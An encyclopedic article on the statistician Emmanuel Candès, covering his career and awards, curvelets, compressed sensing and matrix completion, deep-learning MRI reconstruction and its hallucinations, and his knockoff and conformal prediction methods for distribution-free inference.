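# Emmanuel Candès: his career, sparse recovery, and distribution-free inference for machine learning

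## From École Polytechnique to Stanford: education, posts and honors

Emmanuel Candès (born in Paris in 1970) is a mathematician and statistician at Stanford University, where he holds the Barnum-Simons Chair in Mathematics and Statistics. He became known in the mid-2000s for compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns. Much of his later work concerns how far one can trust a machine-learning model's output. His methods come with proofs and require no knowledge of the model's inner workings, which makes them relevant to trustworthy AI. According to 陳's *史丹福教授：AI安全是數學挑戰* (2026), an article on a Hong Kong news site, Candès regards AI safety as a mathematical challenge rather than a software problem.

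### Paris and the Stanford doctorate

Candès earned his engineering diploma at École Polytechnique, outside Paris, in 1993. He had specialized in physics and expected to stay in it. But France was entering a recession, and he feared that a physics thesis would leave him without a job, as he told Paulin, Polisano and colleagues in *Entretien avec Emmanuel Candès* (2014). He turned to applied mathematics instead and, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Emmanuel Candès*, earned an M.Sc. at the Université de Paris VI in 1994. He began with numerical analysis and disliked it, but a course on signal processing and wavelets by Yves Meyer, a founder of wavelet theory, kept him in applied mathematics.

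Candès asked Meyer to supervise a doctorate that he could spend partly in the United States. Meyer thought this was a very bad idea because travel would scatter Candès's attention, and advised him to do the whole doctorate in the United States. By then it was mid-June 1994, five months after American application deadlines. Meyer wrote to colleagues, and the Stanford statistician David Donoho answered first. Two weeks later, Candès left for California.

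Candès's supervisor lived in Berkeley, and the two sometimes went months without meeting. When they did talk, they never discussed the problems Candès was stuck on. He credits those conversations with teaching him "good taste", meaning a sense of which questions matter, and he now tells his own students that two papers that change a field are worth more than ten that do not. In Stanford University's *Emmanuel Candès wins Shaw Prize in math*, he recalls being "blown away by the scientific culture" at Stanford, where people looked at what other fields were struggling with and whether their own tools could help. Donoho remembers him as a student who was "strong, fearless and happy to attack challenges", according to Stanford University's *Emmanuel Candès wins a MacArthur grant* (2017).

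### Edges and sparsity

Candès's doctoral work was about describing images with few numbers. A weighted sum of simple building blocks can represent any image, and the choice of blocks determines how many of the weights matter. An image is sparse in a representation if a few large weights capture nearly all of it. In Fourier analysis, the blocks are sine waves that extend across the whole image, while wavelets are localized oscillations of many sizes.

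Few methods approximate one-dimensional signals, such as sound recordings, better than wavelets. If a signal is smooth except for a single jump, the error of an approximation using the n largest Fourier terms shrinks only like 1/√n, however smooth the signal is elsewhere. With wavelets, the error shrinks as fast as if there were no jump. In *Ridgelets and their Derivatives*, a review for a 1999 conference, Candès called this the "wavelet miracle" and explained why it does not carry over to two dimensions.

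Edges in images are a problem for wavelets because each edge is a jump spread along a whole curve. Candès and Donoho give a short counting argument in *Curvelets*, a paper for the same conference. If the image is divided into squares of side 2^(-j), a smooth curve crosses about 2^j of them, and each wavelet on those squares has a weight of about 2^(-j). The N-th largest weight is therefore about 1/N. If one keeps the m largest, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the rest, or about 1/m. Extra smoothness away from the edge does not improve this rate.

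Ridgelets were Candès's first answer to the problem of representing edges efficiently. A ridgelet is constant along a straight line and oscillates like a wavelet across it, so a few ridgelets can capture a long straight edge that would take many wavelets. In *Ridgelets*, Candès and Donoho explain that wavelets suit pointlike features, while ridgelets suit lines in two dimensions and planes in three. As more ridgelets are added, the approximation error for an image with one straight edge falls as fast as it would without the edge. On curved edges, however, ridgelets do no better than wavelets.

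Curvelets solve this by splitting the image into frequency bands, then cutting each band into squares and applying the ridgelet transform inside each square. Bands with finer detail get smaller squares, so that a curvelet of length ℓ is about ℓ² wide. This proportion matches the geometry of a smooth curve, which strays from its tangent by roughly ℓ² over a distance ℓ and so is straight enough for a ridgelet inside a small enough square.

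The table gives the squared error that remains after m terms for an image that is smooth except along a smooth curved edge. The rates omit constant factors.

| Building blocks | Squared error with m terms |
|---|---|
| Sine waves (Fourier) | 1/√m |
| Wavelets | 1/m |
| Ridgelets | 1/m |
| Curvelets | (log m)³/m² |
| Pieces fitted to the known edge | 1/m² |

Cutting the squared error a hundredfold requires 10,000 times as many sine waves, 100 times as many wavelets, or somewhat more than ten times as many curvelets. The curvelet figure exceeds ten because of a logarithmic factor.

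The last row of the table shows why the result surprised people. Many researchers believed that an efficient description had to adapt to each image, by first finding the edges and then fitting the building blocks to them. Candès and Donoho showed that no reasonable adaptive scheme can improve on 1/m², and that curvelets, which are the same for every image, come within a logarithmic factor of it. Finding edges in a noisy, blurred picture is hard, so a method that can skip that step is attractive in practice. The theorem describes only what happens as m grows large, and it covers only idealized images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, which leaves out hair, grass and most other texture.

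Candès completed his doctoral thesis, *Ridgelets: theory and applications*, in 1998. He developed curvelets with Donoho a year later. Accounts of the doctorate sometimes confuse the two inventions, and Candès himself spoke of curvelets when Paulin and colleagues asked about his thesis.

### Caltech and the return to Stanford

Candès stayed on at Stanford as an assistant professor of statistics from 1998 to 2000, though he was not at all sure he belonged in research. He had interviewed with banks in New York and planned to join one after finishing seven papers. In 2000 he moved to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where his nearest colleagues worked on very different topics and he worked mostly alone.

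He told Paulin and colleagues that his first doctoral students, who arrived around 2002 or 2003, changed his mind. He was now responsible for someone else's career and had to find problems that would create opportunities for them. By 2004 the group had five or six members, and compressed sensing, which he had come to through curvelets, was growing quickly. He never embraced the idea of science as an all-consuming passion, and when Caltech colleagues made him feel that he lacked it, he would answer that science was a good job, but a job.

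Candès held Caltech's Ronald and Maxine Linde professorship from 2006. He returned to Stanford in 2009 as professor of mathematics and statistics. He was at first on leave from Caltech, which is why some biographies say he held the Linde chair until 2009 and others until 2011. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics dates his Barnum-Simons Chair from 2012. He chaired the statistics department from 2015 to 2018, according to his Stanford University faculty profile, *Emmanuel Candes*.

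Stanford Data Science's *Emmanuel Candes* lists Candès as the initiative's founding director, from 2018 to March 2025. The initiative set up research centers in fields from astrophysics to neuroscience, funded graduate fellowships and led the creation of Marlowe, a university computing cluster built on graphics processors, the chips that run most modern AI. The economist Guido Imbens succeeded him. Candès had long planned to return to full-time research, according to *Guido Imbens named director of Stanford Data Science*, a notice from the university's economic policy institute, SIEPR, but he stayed in charge of Marlowe. In May 2026 Stanford merged the initiative into its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). According to Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026), Candès became an associate director of the enlarged institute, responsible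 for computational resources. His role does not include AI policy.

### From signals to guarantees

In 2017 Candès described compressed sensing to The Stanford Daily as "a previous life of sorts". He was now studying how plentiful data changes statistics. Biologists who once asked whether one particular gene had an effect could now use a DNA microarray to get noisy readings on thousands of genes at once, and had to work out which of them meant anything. If 10,000 genes have no effect and each is tested at the customary 5 percent level, about 500 will look significant by chance. Scientists now "collect data first and ask questions later", Candès told Stanford University that year, and he thought the foundations of statistics needed rethinking as a result. This work led to knockoffs, a method for limiting the share of findings that are false. Conformal prediction, which puts error margins around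 a model's predictions, became another of his main subjects.

Both methods offer statistical guarantees, which are proven statements about how often a procedure goes wrong. If an interval comes with a 90 percent guarantee, at least 90 percent of such intervals will contain the true value over many uses. The guarantee does not identify the intervals that miss it.

A guarantee is worth little when its assumptions fail. Classical statistical methods often assume a formula for how the data arise, such as a bell curve for errors. Candès's recent methods are designed to avoid such formulas. In the simplest setting, they assume only that the cases used to check a model and the cases it is later applied to are random draws from the same population.

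That matters because these models are black boxes. In Quanta Magazine's 2024 interview *How Is AI Changing the Science of Prediction?*, Candès used the term for algorithms, such as those of deep learning, that are so complex they are hard to analyze mathematically. One can still give a black box an input and compare its output with the truth.

His example was a university that uses such a model to predict how well applicants will do. The university sets aside a random group of students whose grades it already knows, measures the model's errors for them, and uses these to put a range around each new prediction. Two applicants might both have a predicted grade average of 3.4, but with a range of 3.3 to 3.5 for one and 2.9 to 3.9 for the other, a difference an admissions officer would want to know. The ranges contain the true grade a prescribed fraction of the time, however the model works,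 because the students were chosen at random. This reasoning no longer applies if next year's applicants differ from those students.

### Honors

In 2006 Candès received the Alan T. Waterman Award, the US National Science Foundation's highest honor, which goes to researchers early in their careers and then carried a grant of $500,000 over three years. According to Caltech's *Candes Receives Waterman Award*, the award recognized his tools for representing wave signals, including ridgelets and curvelets, and his new way of sampling signals directly in compressed form. He described the common thread as "finding good representations" and compared it to choosing numerals, because addition is easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones.

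Candès and the mathematician Terence Tao shared the 2010 George Pólya Prize for their work on the theory of compressed sensing and of matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a large table (R&D World, *George Pólya Prize awarded to Emmanuel Candès and Terence Tao*, 2010). In 2014 the National Academy of Sciences elected Candès to its applied mathematical sciences section.

Candès received a MacArthur Fellowship in 2017, with a stipend of $625,000 and no conditions. The foundation cited his work on recovering signals and completing matrices from incomplete data. Candès told The Stanford Daily that his research had "changed enormously" since that work. He took the award as encouragement to try something different once his term as department chair ended.

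In 2020 Candès shared the Princess of Asturias Award for Technical and Scientific Research with Ingrid Daubechies, Terence Tao and Yves Meyer, the teacher who had sent him to America. In the Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Yves Meyer, Ingrid Daubechies, Terence Tao and Emmanuel Candès* (2020), the jury credited Meyer and Daubechies with leading the development of wavelet theory, and Tao and Candès with compressed sensing and the resulting advances in medical imaging.

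Candès received the 2026 Shaw Prize in Mathematical Sciences in Hong Kong on November 10. He split the $1.2 million equally with Camillo De Lellis of the Institute for Advanced Study, as 肖 reported in *7位科学家获颁2026年度邵逸夫奖* (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. De Lellis won his half for work on singularities in geometry and fluid flow. In its account of Candès's half, the Institute of Mathematical Statistics discusses knockoffs as well as signal recovery. It expects that knockoffs could matter as much to statistics as compressed sensing has to image processing, though they are still far from that.

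The same account names a collaborator for every result. It lists Justin Romberg, Tao and Donoho for compressed sensing, and Benjamin Recht and Tao for matrix completion. Candès worked with his then student Carlos Fernandez-Granda on super-resolution, the recovery of fine detail from coarse measurements, and with his then postdoc Rina Foygel Barber on knockoffs. He told Stanford University that without his colleagues and former students "none of this would be happening".

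## Compressed sensing: recovering a signal from few measurements

Many instruments record weighted sums of the quantities their users want, and a computer has to recover those quantities from the sums. An MRI scanner, for example, measures how strongly waves of different frequencies are present in a slice of the body. We can write the measurements as y = Ax, where x is a list of N unknown numbers (the signal), y is a list of K measurements and A is a table of known weights. When K is smaller than N, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so if any signal fits the measurements, infinitely many do. Choosing among them requires knowing something else about x, which in compressed sensing is that x is sparse.

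In an example Candès gave Quanta Magazine, x holds the effect of each of a million genetic variants on some trait, and each person studied supplies one equation. Under classical theory, finding x requires data from a million people. If only 20 or 30 variants matter, fewer people can be enough, even though nobody knows beforehand which variants those are.

### Why the smallest sum tends to be sparse

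The equation x1 + 2·x2 = 2 has one measurement and two unknowns. Three of its solutions are:

| Solution (x1, x2) | Nonzero entries | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Least squares, the classical choice, picks (0.4, 0.8), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. ℓ1 minimization picks (0, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. The points with a given sum of squares form a circle around the origin, while those with a given sum of absolute values form a diamond with its corners on the axes. If each shape grows until it touches the line of solutions, the circle touches it away from the axes, but the diamond touches it at a corner, where one coordinate is zero.

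Searching directly for the solution with the fewest nonzero entries is impractical because the number of possibilities quickly becomes too large to check. If 128 of 512 entries are nonzero, they could occupy more than 10^120 different sets of positions. ℓ1 minimization avoids this search because it is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

The example also shows how ℓ1 minimization can fail. The solution (2, 0) fits the equation and is as sparse as (0, 1). If (2, 0) is the true signal, ℓ1 minimization gives the wrong answer, and no other method could distinguish the two from this one measurement. Recovery therefore requires a condition on the measurements as well as sparsity.

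The ℓ1 method predates compressed sensing. Seismologists used it in the 1970s to map reflecting layers underground, and in the mid-1980s Santosa and Symes proposed it for recovering trains of spikes from incomplete data. Statisticians knew it from the lasso, Robert Tibshirani's 1996 method for fitting regressions with few variables. But no one had proved that it works with so few measurements.

### The phantom experiment and its theorem

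Candès, Romberg and Tao begin *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (2004) with what they call a puzzling numerical experiment. They took the Logan-Shepp phantom, a standard test image that represents a cross-section of the head with a few ellipses. They kept only 512 samples of its frequency content along each of 22 lines through the center, a star-shaped pattern that many real devices can follow. Setting the missing frequencies to zero, a common approach in medical imaging, left severe artifacts across the image.

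Instead, they chose the image with the smallest total variation among all those that matched the samples. Total variation is the sum, over all pixels, of the size of the jump in brightness from one pixel to its neighbors. The phantom consists of flat regions, so jumps occur only along outlines, and minimizing total variation amounts to ℓ1 minimization applied to the jumps. This method recovered the phantom exactly, and did the same for other phantoms, including one made of ten ellipses drawn at random.

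The paper's main theorem covers a simpler case, a one-dimensional signal with a few spikes. With high probability, ℓ1 minimization recovers the signal exactly if

K ≥ C · S · log N

Here N is the length of the signal, and S is the number of nonzero entries, whose positions are unknown. K is the number of randomly chosen frequencies measured. The natural logarithm, log, grows slowly, from about 7 for a thousand entries to about 14 for a million. The constant C depends on how small a chance of failure one wants.

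No method can recover every such signal from fewer than about 2S frequencies, so the formula is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. For a failure probability that shrinks like 1/N, the constant C is about 59, which works out to about 370 frequencies per nonzero entry for a signal of 512 entries. In simulations with signals of that length, Candès and colleagues found that eight frequencies per nonzero entry were practically always enough, and that five were enough about 80 percent of the time.

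Choosing the frequencies at random matters because a regular pattern of unmeasured frequencies can hide a signal completely. For example, a signal of 1,024 entries with a spike at every 32nd position has frequency content only at every 32nd frequency, so measuring the other 992 frequencies gives only zeros. A random choice is very unlikely to leave such a regular pattern of gaps.

### Restricted isometry

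The theorem about random frequencies applies to one kind of measurement. Candès and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, gave a condition that applies to any table of weights A. For a given S, let δ(S) be the smallest number δ for which

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most S nonzero entries, where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A has the restricted isometry property when δ(S) is small. An isometry is a map that preserves lengths. A cannot preserve all of them, since with fewer rows than columns it must send some nonzero signals to zero, but it can nearly preserve the lengths of the sparse ones.

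This rules out the confusion in the small example. If two signals with S nonzero entries each gave the same measurements, their difference would have at most 2S nonzero entries and A would send it to zero. In the example, the difference between (2, 0) and (0, 1) is (2, −1), whose measurement is 2 + 2·(−1) = 0. The left-hand inequality makes such a difference impossible when δ(2S) is below 1. A somewhat stronger condition, δ(S) + δ(2S) + δ(3S) < 1, ensures that ℓ1 minimization recovers every signal with S nonzero entries.

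Random tables satisfy the condition with very high probability. Suppose the entries of A are independent draws from a bell curve, scaled so that ‖Ax‖² equals ‖x‖² on average. For one fixed x, ‖Ax‖² is a sum of K independent terms, and the chance that it is far from its average falls exponentially as K grows. The condition must hold for every set of S positions, and there are many such sets, but the chance of failure on any of them is still small once K exceeds a constant times S log(N/S). Entries of +1 and −1 chosen by coin flips also work, after scaling.

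The method again worked far better than the proofs guaranteed. With half as many measurements as unknowns, Candès and Tao could guarantee recovery only for signals with up to about 2 nonzero entries per 10,000. In their simulations, recovery worked with up to about 1,700 per 10,000, and they called their bounds "overly pessimistic".

A practical objection is that the condition is hard to check for a particular table. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, proved that the task is NP-hard, which means that an efficient test that worked for every table would also solve a huge class of problems for which no efficient method is known. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends this to approximate checks. Both results concern the worst case, and the difficulty for typical random tables was still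 an open question in 2017. Someone who draws a random table therefore relies on the probability that it satisfies the condition.

### Imperfect sparsity and noise

Real signals rarely have entries that are exactly zero. More often the coefficients shrink steadily when sorted by size, as the wavelet coefficients of photographs do. Candès and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, extended the theory to such signals. Suppose the n-th largest coefficient is at most R·n^(−1/p), where R sets the scale and a smaller p (between 0 and 1) means a faster decline. With K random measurements, the error of ℓ1 minimization is then at most a constant times

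R · (K / log N)^(−r), where r = 1/p − 1/2.

Reconstructing the signal from these K measurements is about as accurate as knowing every coefficient and keeping the K/log N largest. In general, no other choice of K measurements, with any reconstruction method, can do substantially better.

Candès and Tao also saw this as a "universal" way to encode data. A sensor could compare each signal with random patterns and transmit the results without analyzing the signal. The receiver needs to know only the patterns and a representation in which the signal is nearly sparse. Losing half of the measurements would roughly double the squared error in a typical case, whereas losing a few important bits can ruin a conventionally compressed image.

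A month earlier, David Donoho, Candès's former supervisor, had released a manuscript called *Compressed Sensing*, which contained essentially the same theorem for bell-curve measurements. Candès and Tao acknowledged it as independent work. Their own paper used different proofs and also covered coin-flip measurements and random frequencies. The random-frequency case matters most for scanners, which measure frequencies and cannot measure arbitrary random sums.

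When the measurements are noisy, one chooses the signal with the smallest ℓ1 sum among those that match the measurements to within ε, a known limit on the size of the noise. Candès, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, proved that the error for a sparse signal is then at most a constant times ε. The constant is about 8.8 when δ(4S) is 1/5. If the signal is only approximately sparse, the bound has a second term that depends on the size of the entries outside the S largest. Even someone who knew in advance where the nonzero entries were would face an error proportional to ε, so a different method could improve only the constant.

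### Matrix completion

The same reasoning works for tables with missing entries. The central example in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (Candès and Recht, 2008) is a table of Netflix ratings, with a row for each user, a column for each film, and most ratings missing. Guessing the missing ratings is hopeless unless the table has some structure. A few factors, such as a liking for comedy, may account for most of people's tastes. If so, each row is a mixture of a few basic rows, and the smallest number of basic rows needed is the table's rank, r.

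Low rank takes the place of sparsity here. An n-by-n table has n² entries, but if its rank is r, only (2n − r)·r numbers are needed to describe it. For a table with a million rows and columns and a rank of 10, about 20 million numbers describe a trillion entries.

Finding the lowest-rank table that fits the known entries is as intractable as finding the sparsest signal, so Candès and Recht minimized the nuclear norm instead. Any table has a list of nonnegative numbers, called singular values, that measure the strength of its independent patterns. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. Like ℓ1 minimization for signals, this approach replaces a count with a sum that efficient algorithms can minimize.

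Some low-rank tables are still beyond recovery. If a table has a single 1 in one corner and zeros everywhere else, its rank is 1, but someone who sees 90 percent of the entries at random has a 10 percent chance of seeing only zeros. Candès and Recht therefore required that the table's patterns be spread out, and not concentrated in a few rows or columns. They measured this with a quantity called coherence. For tables with low coherence and a rank that is not too large, they proved that nuclear-norm minimization recovers every entry, with very high probability, from

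m ≥ C · n^1.2 · r · log n

known entries at random positions. With C set to 1, the table with a million rows would need about 2.2 billion known entries, or 0.2 percent of the total.

A year later, in *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009), Candès and Tao replaced n^1.2 · log n with n · (log n)^6. For very large tables this is close to the minimum, since any method needs about n·r entries. At a million rows, however, (log n)^6 is about 7 million, so with C again set to 1 the formula gives a number larger than the total number of entries in the table. The formula is useful for showing how the number of entries needed grows with the size of the table. The film example also doesn't meet the theorem's assumption that the known entries are at random positions, because people choose which films to watch and rate.

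### Why it works in scanners

MRI was a motive for this work from the start. In their near-optimal recovery paper, Candès and Tao singled out magnetic resonance angiography, the imaging of blood vessels, where few frequency samples are available. MRI scans are slow because the machine collects samples one after another, so taking fewer samples shortens the scan and reduces blurring from movement.

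Compressed sensing sped up MRI, but restricted isometry does not explain why. Bastounis and Hansen (2014), in *On the absence of the RIP in real-world applications of compressed sensing*, used a simple check called the flip test. They took the wavelet coefficients of an image, reversed their order, simulated the measurements, reconstructed the coefficients and reversed them back. Restricted isometry treats all positions alike, so if it held, this reconstruction would be about as good as one made without the reversal. It was far worse, in one case even with 97 percent of the possible samples. They concluded that the property was absent in all nine applications they listed, including MRI.

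This happens because an image's large wavelet coefficients are concentrated in the coarse levels, and a good sampling pattern takes many samples at the low frequencies that determine those levels. Flipping moves the large coefficients to the fine levels, where samples are scarce. Restricted isometry is sufficient for recovery but not necessary, and Bastounis and Hansen proposed a version that limits the number of nonzero entries separately at each level. Compressed sensing still works in practice, but the objection means that the original guarantee, which covers every sparse signal, does not apply to an actual scan.

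### Learned reconstruction and false detail

By 2026, neural networks had taken over part of the task, but they often still used compressed sensing. A typical compressed-sensing algorithm alternates between adjusting the image to fit the measurements and making it sparser. An "unrolled" network keeps the first step and replaces the second with layers trained on earlier scans. A prostate-imaging study, *High-resolution deep learning-reconstructed T2-weighted imaging for the improvement of image quality*, describes its network as extending compressed sensing in this way. The network was trained on about 10,000 image slices from volunteers.

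The Philips product SmartSpeed Precise combines compressed sensing with two neural networks, according to *Deep learning improves image quality in motion-robust and sedation-free pediatric brain MRI*. One network reconstructs the image under a sparsity constraint, and the other removes ringing and sharpens the image. *Image Quality of 1.5 T MRI Using Dual‐Type Deep Learning Reconstruction* compares the product with conventional compressed sensing in patients with pancreatic cysts. Images from a 1.5-tesla scanner with the networks were comparable to those from a 3-tesla scanner without them, and better in some respects. This comparison was exploratory, and only some of the patients had both scans.

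The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared networks of this type, after clinical studies found their images interchangeable with full scans at fourfold acceleration, which uses a quarter of the data. Quality falls quickly at higher accelerations. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* cites a study of one well-known network in which all images were fit for general diagnosis at fourfold acceleration, 97 percent at sixfold, 62 percent at eightfold and 3 percent at twelvefold.

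False detail in a reconstructed image is more worrying than blur, because a blurred image at least looks unreliable. Researchers use the term hallucination when an image shows a plausible structure that is not in the body or omits a real one. Any reconstruction from incomplete data fills the gaps with prior assumptions, and according to *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025), the risk of hallucination rises as scans get faster and supply less data. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) cites a published report in which deep-learning reconstruction inserted a false cartilage injury into a patient's joint scan.

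In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) added small disturbances that looked like random noise to the input, and the networks they tested readily produced false structures. They designed the disturbances to do this, so we can infer little from the result about how often ordinary noise has the same effect. But the usual image-quality scores could not reliably detect the false structures, so a good score is weak evidence that an image is faithful.

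Researchers are now building tools to find such errors. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) presents a method that flags suspicious patches, and tests it on a neural network and on a total-variation method related to the one in the phantom experiment. A medical officer helped review the flagged patches in four test images, and the great majority contained some anomaly. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) combines theoretical limits with an algorithm for judging whether a method's reconstructions can be trusted, and tests it on accelerated MRI and satellite images.

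## Guarantees without a model: knockoffs and conformal prediction

Compressed sensing shows when an algorithm can pick out the few variables that matter. With noisy data, an ℓ1 method such as the lasso still produces a list of variables, but some will be there by chance, and the list doesn't show how many. From about 2014, Candès increasingly studied how far one can trust an algorithm's findings and predictions.

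He links this question to the reproducibility crisis in science. Researchers adjust their models "until something clicks", he told Quanta Magazine. He does not object to this searching, but he wants safeguards so that the resulting claims have a good chance of holding up in an independent experiment.

### Knockoffs

One such safeguard is a limit on the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are wrong. If a method with an FDR of at most 10 percent reports 100 genes, about ten or fewer should be false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the FDR in 1995, along with a procedure that uses p-values to control it. A p-value is the probability of getting evidence at least as strong as that observed if a variable has no effect. Their proof required the p-values to be independent, which they rarely are when the variables are correlated.

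*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) describes a method that does not use p-values. It starts by building a fake copy, or knockoff, of each variable. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the real variables do, and each knockoff has the same correlation with every other real variable as its original has. Shuffling a variable's values would not work. A gene with no effect on a disease may still correlate with it because it is near a gene that does have an effect. A shuffled copy loses that correlation, so the original looks stronger than its copy and appears to matter.

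The method then runs the lasso, which penalizes the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, on the real variables and their knockoffs together. When the penalty is very large, all coefficients are zero, and as it falls, variables enter the model one at a time. Each variable's score is the penalty at which it enters. For each pair of a real variable and its knockoff, W is the larger of the two scores, with a plus sign if the real variable entered first and a minus sign if the knockoff did.

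The method then reports every variable whose W is at least some threshold t. If a variable has no effect, it and its knockoff are interchangeable, so the sign of its W is a coin flip. Variables without effects therefore produce about as many values below −t as above t. Nobody can count the false findings above t, but anyone can count the values below −t, which gives an estimate of the false share:

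(number of W ≤ −t) / (number of W ≥ t)

If 50 real variables and 5 knockoffs pass the threshold, the estimate is 10 percent. The method uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is no higher than the target.

A slightly stricter version, knockoff+, adds 1 to the count of knockoffs. Barber and Candès proved that it keeps the FDR at or below the target even in finite samples. Because of the extra 1, knockoff+ with a target of 10 percent reports either at least ten variables or none, so it is of little use when only three or four effects exist.

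In one simulation, they used 3,000 observations of 1,000 variables, of which 30 had an effect, and a target FDR of 20 percent.

| Method | Actual FDR | Share of real effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoff+ | 15% | 62% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 19% | 49% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, corrected for dependent p-values | 2% | 19% |

Knockoff+ and the corrected procedure both have proofs for this setting, but the corrected procedure misses four in five effects. Barber and Candès also searched for mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs and compared the results with published lists of mutations more common in treated patients. Most of the selected positions were on the lists. The knockoff selections matched the lists slightly better overall than the Benjamini–Hochberg selections, though this varied by drug.

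### Model-X knockoffs

The original proof assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of the variables plus bell-curve noise, and that there are at least as many observations as variables. Genetic studies usually violate the second condition and often the first. In *Panning for Gold* (2016), Candès, Fan and colleagues removed both conditions with model-X knockoffs, which require the joint distribution of the variables to be known but assume nothing about how the outcome depends on them.

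The knockoffs are now random draws, made without looking at the outcome. Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the variables and knockoffs unchanged. A variable is irrelevant if it adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known. For irrelevant variables, the signs are again coin flips, whichever algorithm supplies the scores, even a black box, as long as it treats real and knockoff columns alike.

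Ordinary p-values can fail badly in such problems. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with 500 observations and 200 variables. A variable with no effect should have a p-value below 0.05 in 5 percent of cases, but in the simulations this happened in 17 to 19 percent.

The assumption that the distribution of the variables is known holds in some experiments, where researchers set the variables themselves, for instance by choosing which genes to disable. More often they have to estimate the distribution, perhaps from many genomes of people whose disease status they do not know. In simulations, an estimate of the correlations that was off by nearly 50 percent gave almost the same results as the true values, and the FDR stayed within its 10 percent target even for much worse estimates. These results are encouraging, but the 2016 paper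 contains no theorem to support them.

The paper's main application was Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The data covered 377,749 genetic variants in 4,913 people. Neighboring variants are often almost identical, so the team grouped them into 71,145 clusters and looked for clusters relevant to the disease. They made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the data. Work on the linear case also continues. *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* (2026) deals with directional errors, such as reporting an effect with the wrong sign.

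### Split conformal prediction

Knockoffs help decide which variables matter, while conformal prediction puts a range around each prediction. Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and colleagues first developed conformal prediction in the late 1990s. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos, working with them, introduced the simpler "split" version that most people now use. Candès and his collaborators later extended conformal prediction.

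In Candès's example of college grades, suppose the university sets aside 99 randomly chosen students with known grades as its calibration data. It sorts the model's errors for these students by size, from smallest to largest, regardless of sign. For 90 percent coverage, it takes the 90th error. If that error is 0.4, a prediction of 3.4 becomes a range of 3.0 to 3.8.

The proof is short. All 100 students, including the new one, are random draws from the same population, so their errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the students would not change the errors' joint distribution. The new student's error, though still unknown, is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 if there are no ties. The range contains the true grade exactly when the new error is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which means that its rank among all 100 is 90 or lower. The probability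 of this is 90/100, and ties can only raise it.

In general, with n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, one takes the k-th smallest error, where

k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With fewer than nine calibration students, k is larger than n at 90 percent coverage, and the only valid range is infinitely wide.

A poor model makes large errors, so its ranges are wide, but they are still valid. The calibration students must not be in the training data, because a model usually makes smaller errors on cases it was fitted to. The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration groups. With one particular group of 99, the long-run coverage would typically be between 87 and 93 percent.

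### Ranges of different widths

The basic method gives every student the same margin of 0.4, even if some grades are much harder to predict than others. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) starts from a model that predicts a range for each case, trained to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles of the outcome. For the 95th percentile, training penalizes guessing too low 19 times as heavily as guessing too high, which pushes the estimate up until only about one outcome in 20 exceeds it.

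Such a model has no guarantee of its own, so calibration corrects its ranges. For each calibration student, one measures how far the true grade lies outside the predicted range, with a negative distance if the grade is inside. The 90th smallest of the 99 values is the correction. If it is 0.05, both ends of every range move outward by 0.05. A predicted range of 3.35 to 3.45 becomes 3.3 to 3.5, and one of 2.95 to 3.85 becomes 2.9 to 3.9. If the correction is negative, the ranges shrink. The same rank argument applies as before.

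Romano and colleagues tested the method on 11 standard datasets, including medical spending and bicycle rentals, with 20 random splits of each. The table shows the results for neural networks with a target coverage of 90 percent. Interval widths are given as multiples of the average size of the outcome.

| Method | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, one width for all | 2.16 | 89.92% |
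| Split conformal, errors scaled by estimated difficulty | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Quantile regression without calibration | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.40 | 90.05% |

Calibrated quantile regression produced prediction intervals about a third narrower than the basic method's. Without calibration, quantile regression fell only slightly short of the target coverage here, but Romano and colleagues cite another study in which the coverage of quantile regression networks ranged from the intended 95 percent to well below 50 percent, depending on tuning.

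### Average coverage and coverage for a particular person

All of these guarantees concern marginal coverage, the average over all cases. Suppose that 80 percent of students belong to group A and 20 percent to group B. If the ranges contain the true grade for 95 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B, the average is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. The university has kept its promise, but students in group B face six times the error rate of group A. Each of them would want conditional coverage, a rate of 90 percent for students like them.

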